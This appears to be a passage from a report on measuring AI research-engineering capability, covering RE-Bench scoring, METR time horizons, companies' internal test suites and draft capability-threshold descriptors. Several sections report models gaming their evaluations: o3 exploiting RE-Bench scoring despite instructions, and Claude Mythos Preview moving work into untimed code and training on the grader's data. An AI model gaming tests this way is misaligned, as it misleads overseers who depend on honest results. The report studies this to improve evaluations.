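Owen showed them two sample tests that were too hard for AI systems at the time. One was to change a language model's attention mechanism, the part that relates each word to the others, then do some retraining and measure the result. The other was to find the cause of a timing error in code that runs on graphics chips. Six of the eight expected AI that could do this kind of work to automate a significant part of AI R&D. One said it would take over 60% of their working time.

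Even a researcher who saves 60% of the hours in every project can finish at most 2.5 times as many projects if the other 40% takes as long as before. The gain would be smaller if experiments had to wait for computing power, which three of the eight mentioned as a possible obstacle.

The two sceptics expected roughly the same abilities from AI as their colleagues did, but doubted that those abilities would matter much. One of them said a well-defined experiment takes "hours or days in a multi-month project", and argued that researchers doing something new need to write the code themselves to understand what went wrong later. Another interviewee said that if an AI agent reports that a new method failed, the researcher can't tell whether the method is bad or the agent made a mistake.

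Eight people's guesses about two examples are too little evidence to show how much engineering slows research. They still support starting with engineering, because it takes up so many of a researcher's hours and a program can often check the result.

### Seven tasks and how METR scores them

Neither of Owen's examples came from RE-Bench (Research Engineering Benchmark), which Wijk and colleagues at METR published in November 2024. It has seven machine learning tasks, each of which takes a person several hours of engineering. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) relies on it to judge how close Google's models are to the company's AI R&D thresholds. One task is to train GPT-2, a small, old language model, to answer questions. Another is the Scaling Law Experiment. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size and amount of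 training. One of Owen's interviewees had suggested working one out as an example of research that would be harder to automate.

In the Optimize LLM Foundry task, the model receives a script that fine-tunes a language model (trains an existing model a little further) and has to make the script run faster. The original script takes 300 seconds, and a human-written reference solution takes 94. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the time to 47 seconds.

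Results from different tasks come in different units, so the testers put them on a common scale:

normalised score = (result − starting solution) / (reference solution − starting solution)

On RE-Bench, a model that returns the starting code unchanged scores 0, and one that matches the reference solution scores 1. Scores can exceed 1. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a newer engineering test, uses the same formula but replaces the reference solution with an estimate of the best possible result, and caps scores at 1.

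The normalised score depends heavily on the unit of the raw result. With Gemini 3.1 Pro's times in seconds, the formula gives (300 − 47) / (300 − 94), or about 1.23. Converting the same times to runs per hour gives about 2.5, and taking their logarithms, which gives equal credit for every halving, gives 1.6. Google describes the score on this task as double the human baseline. That matches none of the three, so it may mean that the script ran in half the time. *OWE-Bench* warns that its normalised scores aren't percentages of human capability. The same is true of RE-Bench, so an average of 1.27 does not mean that a model is 27% better than an engineer.

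### Why the best of sixteen attempts flatters a model

A tester who allows 32 hours for a task can give the model a single long attempt, in which it can learn from its mistakes and build on what worked, or sixteen two-hour attempts, each starting from scratch. If the tester keeps only the best of the sixteen results, the other fifteen attempts use computing time but don't lower the score. Testers call this best-of-k scoring, where k is the number of attempts.

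Google DeepMind used sixteen two-hour attempts, following the method of the original RE-Bench study. It ran each task 24 times, repeatedly drew sixteen of those runs at random, and recorded the best score in each draw. For the Scaling Law Experiment, it used the average score instead, because the model couldn't see its scores while working and so couldn't select its best attempt.

A weak model can look strong if it gets many attempts at a task. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds one time in ten will succeed at least once in sixteen attempts about 81% of the time, and one that succeeds 35% of the time is almost certain to. Real attempts are less independent. A model may pass two tasks every time and never pass the other five, in which case more attempts don't help.

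Models benefit more than people do from making many separate attempts, because a model's attempts are cheap and can run in parallel. An engineer would probably spend much of each two-hour attempt reading the code, and would remember what went wrong last time, so sixteen separate attempts would be an odd use of the engineer's time.

Best-of-k is still a fair measure of some real work. A company that wants a faster script can generate sixteen and keep the fastest. But it can't run a training job costing millions of dollars sixteen times to find the best result, and when no program can score the results, someone has to read all sixteen. For this reason, two of Owen's interviewees suggested that testers compare a model's best performance with its average.

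Gemini 3 Pro's performance looks quite different depending on the scoring method. Under Google's method, its average was 1.04, slightly better than the reference solutions. In METR's records, which count each run as a pass or a fail, it passed 35% of the time. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since Google left out two tasks that need internet access.

### From 9% to 97%

METR later included the RE-Bench tasks in its work on time horizons, which estimates the length of tasks a model can complete. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* collects the pass rates from METR's published logs. A selection follows, with each model's release year.

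| Model | Year | Runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0% |
| o1 | 2024 | 7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 2024 | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 11% |
| o3 | 2025 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 62% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2026 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 97% |

The best models failed at least nine times in ten when RE-Bench came out, but little more than a year later one model hardly ever failed. Progress in between was uneven. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse than the older GPT-5, which could be due to chance, the tools METR gave it, or the model itself. With so few tasks, small differences in the table don't mean much. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 would fit 38 passes in 39 runs, and even if chance were the only source of error, the true pass rate could then be anywhere from about 87% to nearly 100%.

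Google DeepMind reported an average RE-Bench score of 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, using Deep Think, a mode in which the model reasons for longer. Google judged this to be below its alert threshold, the score at which it would worry that a model might reach one of its AI R&D levels before the next round of testing. It has not disclosed the threshold. In May, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) gave no new RE-Bench score and relied on the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

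Google reasons that RE-Bench covers only a narrow part of what AI researchers do, so a model with a low score is unlikely to speed up AI progress much. This argument is sound while scores are low, but it is harder to apply to a model whose average is above that of the human-written solutions. A high score on such a narrow test doesn't show that the model would speed up progress much, either. By 2026 RE-Bench could no longer give Google much reassurance, but it couldn't show that a model had reached either level.

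Whether RE-Bench is saturated depends on how one scores it. In a presentation, the EvalEval Coalition (2026) defines saturation as the point where the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest achievable score. The coalition found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 language model tests. By this definition, RE-Bench isn't quite saturated in METR's pass-or-fail records, because Claude Opus 4.6 is 35 percentage points ahead of the next model. But it can't separate Claude Opus 4.6 from anything better, and companies have released several stronger models since, so as a pass-or-fail test it is saturated for today's leading models.

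The normalised scores can distinguish between models for longer. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, rescored eight tests and found that much of their saturation came from the scoring rather than the tasks. On ALE-Bench, one of the eight, the contest scores separate the top ten systems, but all ten tie when scored only on whether they match the median human. RE-Bench's scores have no such cap, so testers could go on ranking models by how fast they make the script run. That ranking would be useful, but a model that cuts the script's runtime to 30 seconds hasn't shown that it can do any other kind of research.

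### Points that a model did not earn

Some of the high scores came from models that exploited the scoring instead of doing the task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this behaviour in models from more than one developer. On one RE-Bench task, OpenAI's o3 eventually did it in every run. METR found it more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench as on HCAST, another METR task suite, perhaps because models can read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench. People who attempted METR's tasks could also earn money from a high score, but METR knows of only one who did anything similar.

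METR tried several instructions telling o3 not to cheat on Optimize LLM Foundry, but they hardly helped, and o3 still planned to exploit the scoring in most runs. METR looks for these runs and excludes them from the results it reports, but expects to miss some. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 47-second result came from the same task. Google may well have checked that result by hand, but its model card doesn't mention a check.

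The problem affects the descriptor as well as the scores, because Level 1 depends on automatic scoring. When a weak scoring program is used to choose among many attempts, it will tend to select whichever one found the loophole. The reliability clause therefore has to define such an attempt as a failure.

### Drafting the Level 1 row

A first attempt at describing Level 1 might read:

> Can do AI research engineering.

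This sentence is so vague that two panelists could agree on its wording and still disagree about which models meet it. "Can" fits both o1, at 7% in the table of pass rates, and Claude Opus 4.6, at 97%. "Research engineering" is much too broad. Owen's interviewees used it for writing the first version of an experiment, making existing code more efficient, finding bugs, allocating compute among training runs and monitoring those runs, and RE-Bench covers only some of these. The sentence also leaves out how long the work takes, how much help the model gets and what it costs.

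The repair is to say what the model receives, what it produces and how often:

> Given a goal, working code and a program that scores the result, the AI system completes a research engineering task that would take a skilled person up to about four hours, in at least one attempt in ten.

The repaired sentence describes a model that barely reaches the level, so it could serve as a target descriptor. The range descriptor must also cover stronger models in the level, and it gives each dimension its own clause.

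| Dimension | Level 1 clause | Supporting result | Evidence mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Makes existing training code more efficient and runs small machine learning experiments, where a program can score the result | Gemini 3.1 Pro cut a fine-tuning script from 300 seconds to 47; Gemini 3 Pro roughly doubled the score of earlier Gemini models on the Scaling Law Experiment | Measured |
| Length | Does work that would take a skilled person up to about four hours | RE-Bench tasks take people several hours | Measured |
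| Direction | Works alone once people have supplied the goal, the starting code, the computing environment and the scoring program | RE-Bench supplies all four | Measured |
| Reliability | Succeeds in one attempt in ten at the bottom of the level and nine in ten at the top; an attempt that exploits the scoring is a failure | Pass rates in METR's logs include 11% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6 | Measured |
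| Cost | Costs no more than five times as much as a person doing the work once, with failed attempts included | Google limited its attempts to 32 hours per task but gave no price | Extrapolated |

The breadth clause covers two kinds of work because those are the ones with clear published results. It leaves out debugging, which six of Owen's interviewees thought would make a real difference. Models may well be good at debugging, but a Level 1 descriptor shouldn't include a skill that the test it's based on didn't measure.

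Four hours is a cautious reading of "several", since a higher figure would claim more than the description of the tasks supports.

A success rate as low as one in ten is enough to enter this level because the scoring program finds the successful attempt without anyone's help. If the attempts are independent, someone who runs a model with that rate sixteen times and keeps the best result will have a usable one about four times in five. At higher levels, where people have to judge the results, the same rate would make a model nearly useless. The upper figure is nine in ten, rather than the 97% that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved, because so few runs can't establish a rate much above 90%.

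The factor of five in the cost clause comes from Level 4. The levels are supposed to build on one another, and if Level 1 had a stricter limit, a system could replace a company's whole research staff and still fail the lowest level on cost. If four hours of an engineer's time cost $400, the limit is $2,000 per success, which allows $200 per attempt for a model that succeeds one time in ten and $1,800 for one that succeeds nine times in ten. A two-hour attempt for less than $200 seems quite achievable, but this is an extrapolation because no price has been published.

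That sum leaves out the time a person spends writing the scoring program. That time should count because at Level 1 the program does the checking that people would otherwise do. A company that tunes the same kind of script every month can spread the time over many uses. But for a problem that comes up once, writing a scoring program that a model can't exploit might take longer than solving the problem.

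### Where RE-Bench stops

Every RE-Bench task comes with a goal that someone has already checked makes sense to pursue. A model can make a lot of progress on such a task by trying known techniques and measuring the results. Inventing a better technique seems harder. *MLS-Bench* (2026) tests how well models can improve machine learning methods in twelve areas, and compares their results with the best methods people have found. Claude Opus 4.6, the model with the 97% pass rate, averaged 28.1, against 42.6 for the human methods. It came within four points of them in one area and fell almost 29 points short in another.

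The comparison somewhat favors people, because the best human method in an area is the winner among many researchers' attempts, which is also a kind of best-of-k. The results date from May 2026, and stronger models have appeared since. Still, the same model passed nearly every RE-Bench run, so a Level 1 result clearly doesn't show that a model can improve methods.

Feedback on RE-Bench is also unusually quick. A model working on the fine-tuning script can test within five minutes whether a change helped, and on most tasks it can see its own score. Researchers often have to decide that something works before they can measure it properly. *OWE-Bench* is closer to that situation because it scores the final submission on hidden cases as well as the ones the model could practise on. The model therefore has to judge whether an improvement will carry over to the hidden cases and when to stop.

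The setting is also clean, in that the code runs, the computing environment is ready and nobody else is using it. One of Owen's interviewees said that much of the job was dealing with faults in large computing clusters, which research papers rarely mention, so models have little chance to learn about them. Google made its version even cleaner by dropping the two tasks that need internet access.

Google's version of the test divides the 32 hours into attempts of at most two hours, and the model starts each one with no memory of the others. The results therefore can't show whether the model could keep a project going for a week, or remember days later why it gave up on an idea.

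RE-Bench also doesn't let a model choose the problem. Six of Owen's eight interviewees stressed how much a project depends on its early decisions, although these take little of the total time. One described the choice of topic as "such high leverage" because a project on an unimportant question stays unimportant however well the researcher carries it out. A model could take over most of a researcher's hours while the researcher still chooses every problem.

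## Time horizons as a measure of task length and reliability

RE-Bench tasks are all about the same length, so its scores can't show how a model's success rate changes as tasks get longer. METR devised the time horizon to measure this. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which testers expect it to succeed at a given rate, usually 50% or 80%. A model with a two-hour horizon typically finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would, so the horizon is not the time a model can work alone, as people often assume. METR (2026) tried to correct this misreading in a January note on the method's limits.

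### How METR measures a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method in March 2025. They used 170 tasks from HCAST, RE-Bench and a new set of very short exercises. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, by rewriting parts of it for a graphics chip, takes eight hours. The measurement has four steps:

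1. Professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt the tasks against the clock. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average.
2. Each model attempts each task about eight times, and METR marks every run as a pass or a fail. If a task has a continuous score, the pass mark matches human performance.
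3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's success against the logarithm of the human time. On a logarithmic scale, going from one hour to two is as big a step as going from eight to sixteen.
4. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates.

METR gives every RE-Bench task a length of eight hours because the pass mark is the average score people reached after seven to nine hours. The Level 1 clause can stay at half that length, four hours, because people stopped at around eight hours without having finished the task, and can keep improving a RE-Bench score for as long as they work.

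The fitted curve has this formula:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the model's predicted chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half for any slope. Kwa and colleagues write the same curve as ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (ln h − ln t).

### A worked example

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon at about 12 hours, taken here as 719 minutes. We assume an 80% horizon of 70 minutes. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, so (719 / 70)^β = 4, which gives β = ln 4 / ln(719 / 70) = 1.386 / 2.329, or about 0.6. With that slope, each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by about a third.

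A 40-hour task is 2,400 minutes long. The ratio 2,400 / 719 is 3.34, and 3.34 raised to the power 0.595 is about 2.05, so p = 1 / 3.05, or 33%.

That 33% is extrapolated from a curve fitted mostly to much shorter tasks. The longest tasks in the 2025 suite took people about 30 hours, and very few came near that length. METR warns in a notice on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable. The 33% also depends on an uncertain horizon, since METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. With the same slope, the success rate on a 40-hour task would be 23% at the lower limit and 57% at the upper.

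The slope also varies between models. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relays METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which gives a slope of about 0.8. METR has quoted an average slope of roughly 0.6 per doubling of task length for its first suite. That is nearly 0.9 in the units used here, so the curve in the example is unusually flat.

A model can have very different success rates on tasks of the same length, even at its 50% horizon. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

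### From two seconds to sixteen hours

The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months over that period, and perhaps faster since 2024. The 80% horizons grew at a similar rate but were four to six times shorter.

In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks in the suite from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Only five of those 31 had times measured with people; the other times were estimates. On the new suite, horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old one. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, and the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). The first five rows below show the January figures, from before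 that correction.

| Model | Year | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In January, METR researcher Cotra forecast that the leading time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Cotra thought this was much too conservative, but didn't take the 12-hour figure literally either (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes another METR researcher, David Rein, calling the measurement "extremely noisy" and points out that the apparent acceleration could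 be a statistical artefact.

In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The newsletter post *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported that the model's 50% horizon was roughly 16 hours, at the upper edge of what the suite could measure. METR published the 16-hour warning the same day.

The doubling time is more robust than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data in November, allowing for uncertainty in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were systematically fast or slow. Including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

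### When a model outruns the longest tasks

METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than a model's 50% point to locate it. Suppose a suite has ten tasks of about 16 hours and none longer. A model that passes five of them probably has a horizon near 16 hours, but one that passes all ten could have a horizon of 50 hours or 500, and the results would be the same. This is why the upper limit of the interval is about twice the estimate for most models in the table, but more than five times the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6.

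A ceiling can distort comparisons between models as well. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives about four hours as the 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours, that makes its slope exactly 1, and the formula gives these success rates:

| Time the task takes a person | Claude Opus 4.6, as in the example | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 81% | 94% |
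| 8 hours | 56% | 67% |
| 24 hours | 40% | 40% |
| 40 hours | 33% | 29% |
| 167 hours (one working month) | 17% | 9% |

The stronger model is unlikely to do worse on week-long tasks. The two curves cross because each has its own slope, fitted to shorter tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that giving all models the same slope predicted results on held-out tasks better by 11 of their 12 measures. A shared slope also prevents the curves from crossing, but no fitting method can make up for a lack of long tasks.

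METR typically collects about four human attempts per task, so thirty new tasks of 40 hours each would need 4,800 hours of skilled work, nearly twice the 2,529 hours that people spent on the whole original suite. METR would probably have to rely again on estimates of how long many of these tasks take people.

In METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks, whose human completion times were again estimated, and more open-ended ones. Progress on tasks with checkable answers was still exponential, but models did worse where the work needed judgement. When METR had models design new AI evaluations,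 its staff considered none of them useful.

### Objections and METR's replies

Critics had complained that there were too few tasks well before Claude Opus 4.6. The leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and *How to game the METR plot*, a blog post from that period, counted only 14 tasks in that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the one- to two-hour tasks, but its 50% horizon was 59 minutes because it failed all six of the two- to four-hour tasks. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests, which Anthropic may have chosen not to train it on. The post also points out that the topics are public, so a company could raise its score by training on similar problems, perhaps unintentionally.

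A METR employee replied in the comments that the exponential trend doesn't depend on the logistic curve and holds even with a crude alternative. One of the original authors agreed that the small number and narrow range of tasks were among the main reasons for caution. Under a separate critique, *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, an author explained that the team had made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error margins. These replies defend the trend quite well, but they offer much less support for the horizon of a single model, which a company would need to decide whether that model has crossed a threshold.

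Another problem is that METR times people who are new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues tested this on a small set of METR's own software issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A task that takes a newcomer eight hours might therefore take a maintainer between half an hour and an hour and a half. METR accepts this and advises readers to treat a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelance contractor. This resolves the problem as long as everyone who quotes a time horizon also says whose hours it measures.

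Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are too artificial to show much about real work. He draws partly on METR's own list of differences: a program scores every task, no other people or AI agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 such kinds of "messiness" and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. However, performance improved at a similar rate on the messier half. This is better evidence that messiness lowers performance by a constant amount than that it prevents improvement, but even the messier tasks were scored automatically, so the comparison can't show how models would do on work that nobody knows how to score.

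Horizons also differ widely between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the method to nine existing tests. In early 2025, horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and mathematics, though both were growing at similar rates. The horizon for self-driving grew more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. For questions about videos, length hardly predicted difficulty, and METR advised against using a horizon there.

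That last exception could matter a lot for AI research. A test that ranks work by its length would rate a ten-minute choice of experiment as easy, even if three months of work depended on it. Even within software, human time is an inconsistent guide to difficulty, and the kind of task evidently matters as much. Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for models than two-minute ones, although difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 97% of its runs on RE-Bench, whose tasks METR rates at eight hours, while the curve in the example predicts 56% at that length.

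### Length and reliability at Levels 2 and 3

The Level 2 length clause can use METR's definition of a working day as eight hours of work by a skilled person new to the project. This definition fits because Level 2 tasks come with full instructions and need little background.

The success rate has to be higher than the one in ten that was enough for Level 1, because a person now has to check the results. Suppose checking each result takes an hour and the person redoes every failed task. Ten eight-hour tasks would take 80 hours without AI. With a model that succeeds one time in ten, they would take 82 hours, 10 for checking and 72 for redoing the failures. With a model that succeeds half the time, they would take 50 hours. One half is also the success rate that a horizon test measures best.

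An 80% success rate is a sensible maximum for the level because METR already publishes 80% horizons. A higher rate would go beyond the available evidence. In the worked example, the 95% horizon would be about five minutes, but that figure depends almost entirely on the shape of the curve. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

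Level 3 is harder to draft. A supervised project replaces the work of someone who already knows the company's code and methods, so its length should be measured in that person's hours. Three working days of a staff member's time is 24 hours, but at METR's ratios a newcomer would need 120 to 432 hours for the same work. The ratio probably shrinks on longer projects, because newcomers learn as they go. Still, at 120 newcomer hours, the formula gives Claude Mythos Preview a success rate of only 12%.

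Reliability also needs a different definition at Level 3. The models METR tests work without help, but at this level a person may correct the work. The clause therefore counts a project as a failure if the supervisor has to take it over. The clause on direction covers the number of corrections.

| Clause | Wording | Supporting result | Evidence mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2, length | Does tasks that would take a skilled person who is new to the project up to about eight hours | 50% horizons of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 16 for Claude Mythos Preview | Measured |
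| Level 2, reliability at the bottom | Succeeds unaided in half of its attempts at eight-hour tasks, by criteria fixed beforehand; an attempt that exploits the scoring is a failure | The same horizons | Measured |
| Level 2, reliability at the top | Succeeds in four out of five such attempts | An 80% horizon of about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview | Extrapolated |
| Level 3, length | Carries out projects that would take a member of the research staff from three working days to about three months | METR's results on shorter tasks | Extrapolated |
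| Level 3, reliability | Reaches a result that the supervisor accepts in half of its projects at the bottom of the level and four in five at the top, without the supervisor taking over | Unaided success on shorter tasks | Extrapolated |

The two "measured" marks apply only to software and machine learning engineering with clear success criteria, and they are based on few long tasks. A system that can complete two-day tasks but not three-day projects stays at Level 2.

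### A horizon figure as a threshold

Instead of using descriptors, a company could set the threshold in its policy at a 50% time horizon of 40 hours. This would improve on "dramatic acceleration" in some ways. It combines task length and reliability, outside testers could check it, and the trend in time horizons would give some warning. If horizons double every four months, a company whose best model is at 16 hours has a little over five months before one reaches 40.

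The wide intervals make the threshold hard to apply. Claude Opus 4.6's interval includes 40 hours, so METR's data weren't enough to determine whether the model had crossed the threshold. A cautious company that acted when the upper limit reached 40 hours would have treated the threshold as crossed in February 2026, while one that waited for the lower limit to reach 40 hours would not have. At one doubling every four months, the gap between this model's two limits equals more than a year of progress.

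A model's measured time horizon also depends on the task suite. When METR revised its tasks in January, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, although the model had not changed. GPT-5 would have been below a three-hour threshold under the old suite and above it under the new one. The policy would have to specify a version of the suite, and models would soon saturate that version. Someone would also have to run the test on every important model. METR's page lists Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a published horizon, and METR says it can't promise to cover every release.

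A 40-hour time horizon on software tasks doesn't measure three of the five dimensions: which kinds of research a model can do, how much of the work went into writing its instructions, and what each success cost. A model could reach that horizon without being able to choose a research question. The figure may not even apply to ordinary engineering inside a company, where Naam puts the length of task that models complete 80% of the time at about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI.

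A time horizon would be more useful as an alarm. A company could promise to examine a model against the full descriptor whenever the upper limit of the interval around its time horizon passes 40 hours. The alarm can be imprecise as long as it tends to go off early, and a new edition of the task suite would change when the examination happens without changing what the threshold means.

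## Companies' internal test suites and staff surveys

METR's tasks contain little of the private code and few of the practical problems that researchers at AI companies deal with, so Anthropic and OpenAI built their own tests. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it already had two suites of research tasks and a staff survey. It relied on the suites until models began to pass them, and then on the survey.

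### How Anthropic converts scores into hours

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists six tasks in the first suite and estimates how long a person would need to reach certain scores.

| Task | What the model does | Estimated human effort |
|---|---|---|
| Kernels | Speeds up a kernel, a short program that does one of a model's basic calculations | 4 times faster: 1 hour; 200 times: 8 hours; 300 times: 40 hours |
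| Model training | Speeds up code that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor | 4 times faster: 4 to 8 hours |
| Forecasting | Predicts later values in a series from earlier ones | Matching an expert on the medium version: 8 hours |
| Helping a weaker model | Writes software that helps an older Claude model do better at a text-based task | Score of 0.9: 8 hours |
| Four-legged robot | Trains a controller that makes the robot move well | Score of 12: 4 hours |
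| Compiler | Writes a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language from its specification | 90% of the complex tests: 40 hours |

These hours are less reliable than METR's, because METR timed people on most of its shorter tasks and Anthropic's figures are estimates. On the kernels scale, the hours also rise steeply near the top. Going from a 4× speedup to 200× takes a person seven more hours, but going from 200× to 300× takes another 32.

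Claude Opus 4.6's best speedup on the kernels task was 190 times with Anthropic's standard scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and keeps it working. With an experimental scaffold, it reached 427 times. The model therefore did slightly less than a day's work with the standard scaffold and more than a week's with the experimental one. Anthropic ran each test 30 times and usually reported the best score, so the hours reflect a good attempt rather than a typical one.

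The second suite is closer to research. It contains scaled-down versions of projects Anthropic's researchers have worked on, plus exercises from their training materials. Models can earn partial credit, and the result is a weighted average between 0 and 1. Anthropic set a mark of 0.6; if a model scored below it, Anthropic could be confident that the model was not equivalent to an entry-level researcher. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said this mark came from the judgement of the suite's designer.

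OpenAI took its tests even more directly from its engineers' work. In one, testers restore the company's code to its state before an employee made a change, describe the change to the model, and run hidden tests on what the model writes. In another, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, the model has to find the causes of 20 problems that each delayed a major project by at least a day, using the code and records from each problem. OpenAI's models solved few of these in 2025. OpenAI-Proof Q&A is especially useful because nobody designed the problems to suit a model. It also covers diagnosing failed training runs, which Anthropic's six tasks leave out.

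### Why a low score proves more than a high one

Anthropic calls its tests "rule-out" evaluations. A model that can do an entry-level researcher's whole job must be able to do the small tasks within it, so a model that fails those tasks can't do the job. Passing them doesn't show that a model can do the whole job. In November 2025, Anthropic wrote of Claude Opus 4.5 that the tests covered short tasks a junior researcher might face every day, not the longer work that makes up the full role.

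A low score is stronger evidence than a high one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 98% of models able to do the job would score above the mark, and so would 40% of models that can't do it. Before the test, the chance that a new model can do the job is 50%. A low score cuts that chance to about 3%, but a high score raises it only to 71%. As models improve, more of those that can't do the job will pass anyway. Once 95% of them pass, the test is saturated, and a high score raises the chance only to about 51%.

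A low score on a task shows that a model can't do a job only if the job requires that task. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April 2026, scored below the 90% mark on the compiler's complex tests. But few AI researchers need to write a compiler, so this result is weak evidence that the model couldn't do their job.

Testers must also have got the model's best work out of it. Anthropic found a bug that had limited some models to a fifth of their context window during the tests. It reran the tests on Claude Opus 4.6 and said the new scores didn't change its conclusions. The experimental scaffold is more worrying because it more than doubled a score that had looked like the model's limit.

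### Saturation within a year

Claude Opus 4 was easy to rule out. *Primers • Claude 4*, a summary of its system card, reports that it scored 0.355 on the second suite, well under the mark and worse than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, which scored 0.440. Opus 4's best kernel speedup was 73 times. Six months later, Claude Opus 4.5 passed the mark on the second suite.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Anthropic's mark |
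|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernels, best speedup | 252 times | 190 times (427 with the experimental scaffold) | 399 times | 300 times for 40 hours' work |
| Model training, average speedup | 17 times | 34 times | 52 times | 4 times |
| Compiler, complex tests passed | 69% | 66% | 77% | 90% |
| Second suite | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.65 | 0.6 |

Anthropic already described the first suite as saturated or close to it for Claude Opus 4.5. In February it said it was dropping the suite, but it still reported some scores in April for comparison. The tests are saturated for Anthropic's purpose, which was to show that a model fell short of a threshold. But the speedups still distinguish one model from the next, so the tests are not saturated in the sense used for RE-Bench.

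Models fell short on an easier test for longer. Anthropic used 45 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a public test in which models fix bugs in real software, to check for an earlier stage, the ability to do software tasks that take two to eight hours. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each solved about 21, just short of half. The same models far exceeded the mark for speeding up model training. Uneven results like these are fairly common for AI models.

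Some attempts earned points dishonestly. In the model training task, Claude Mythos Preview moved the computation into a part of the program that wasn't timed. In the forecasting task, it found the scoring program's data and trained on it. Anthropic excluded the attempts it flagged, and people checked all the highest-scoring attempts. Anthropic also acknowledged that its staff had used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested Claude Opus 4.6. It didn't consider this a significant risk, in part because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals of its own, but a test that partly depends on the tested model's honesty is a poor basis for a safety decision.

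### Anthropic asks its staff

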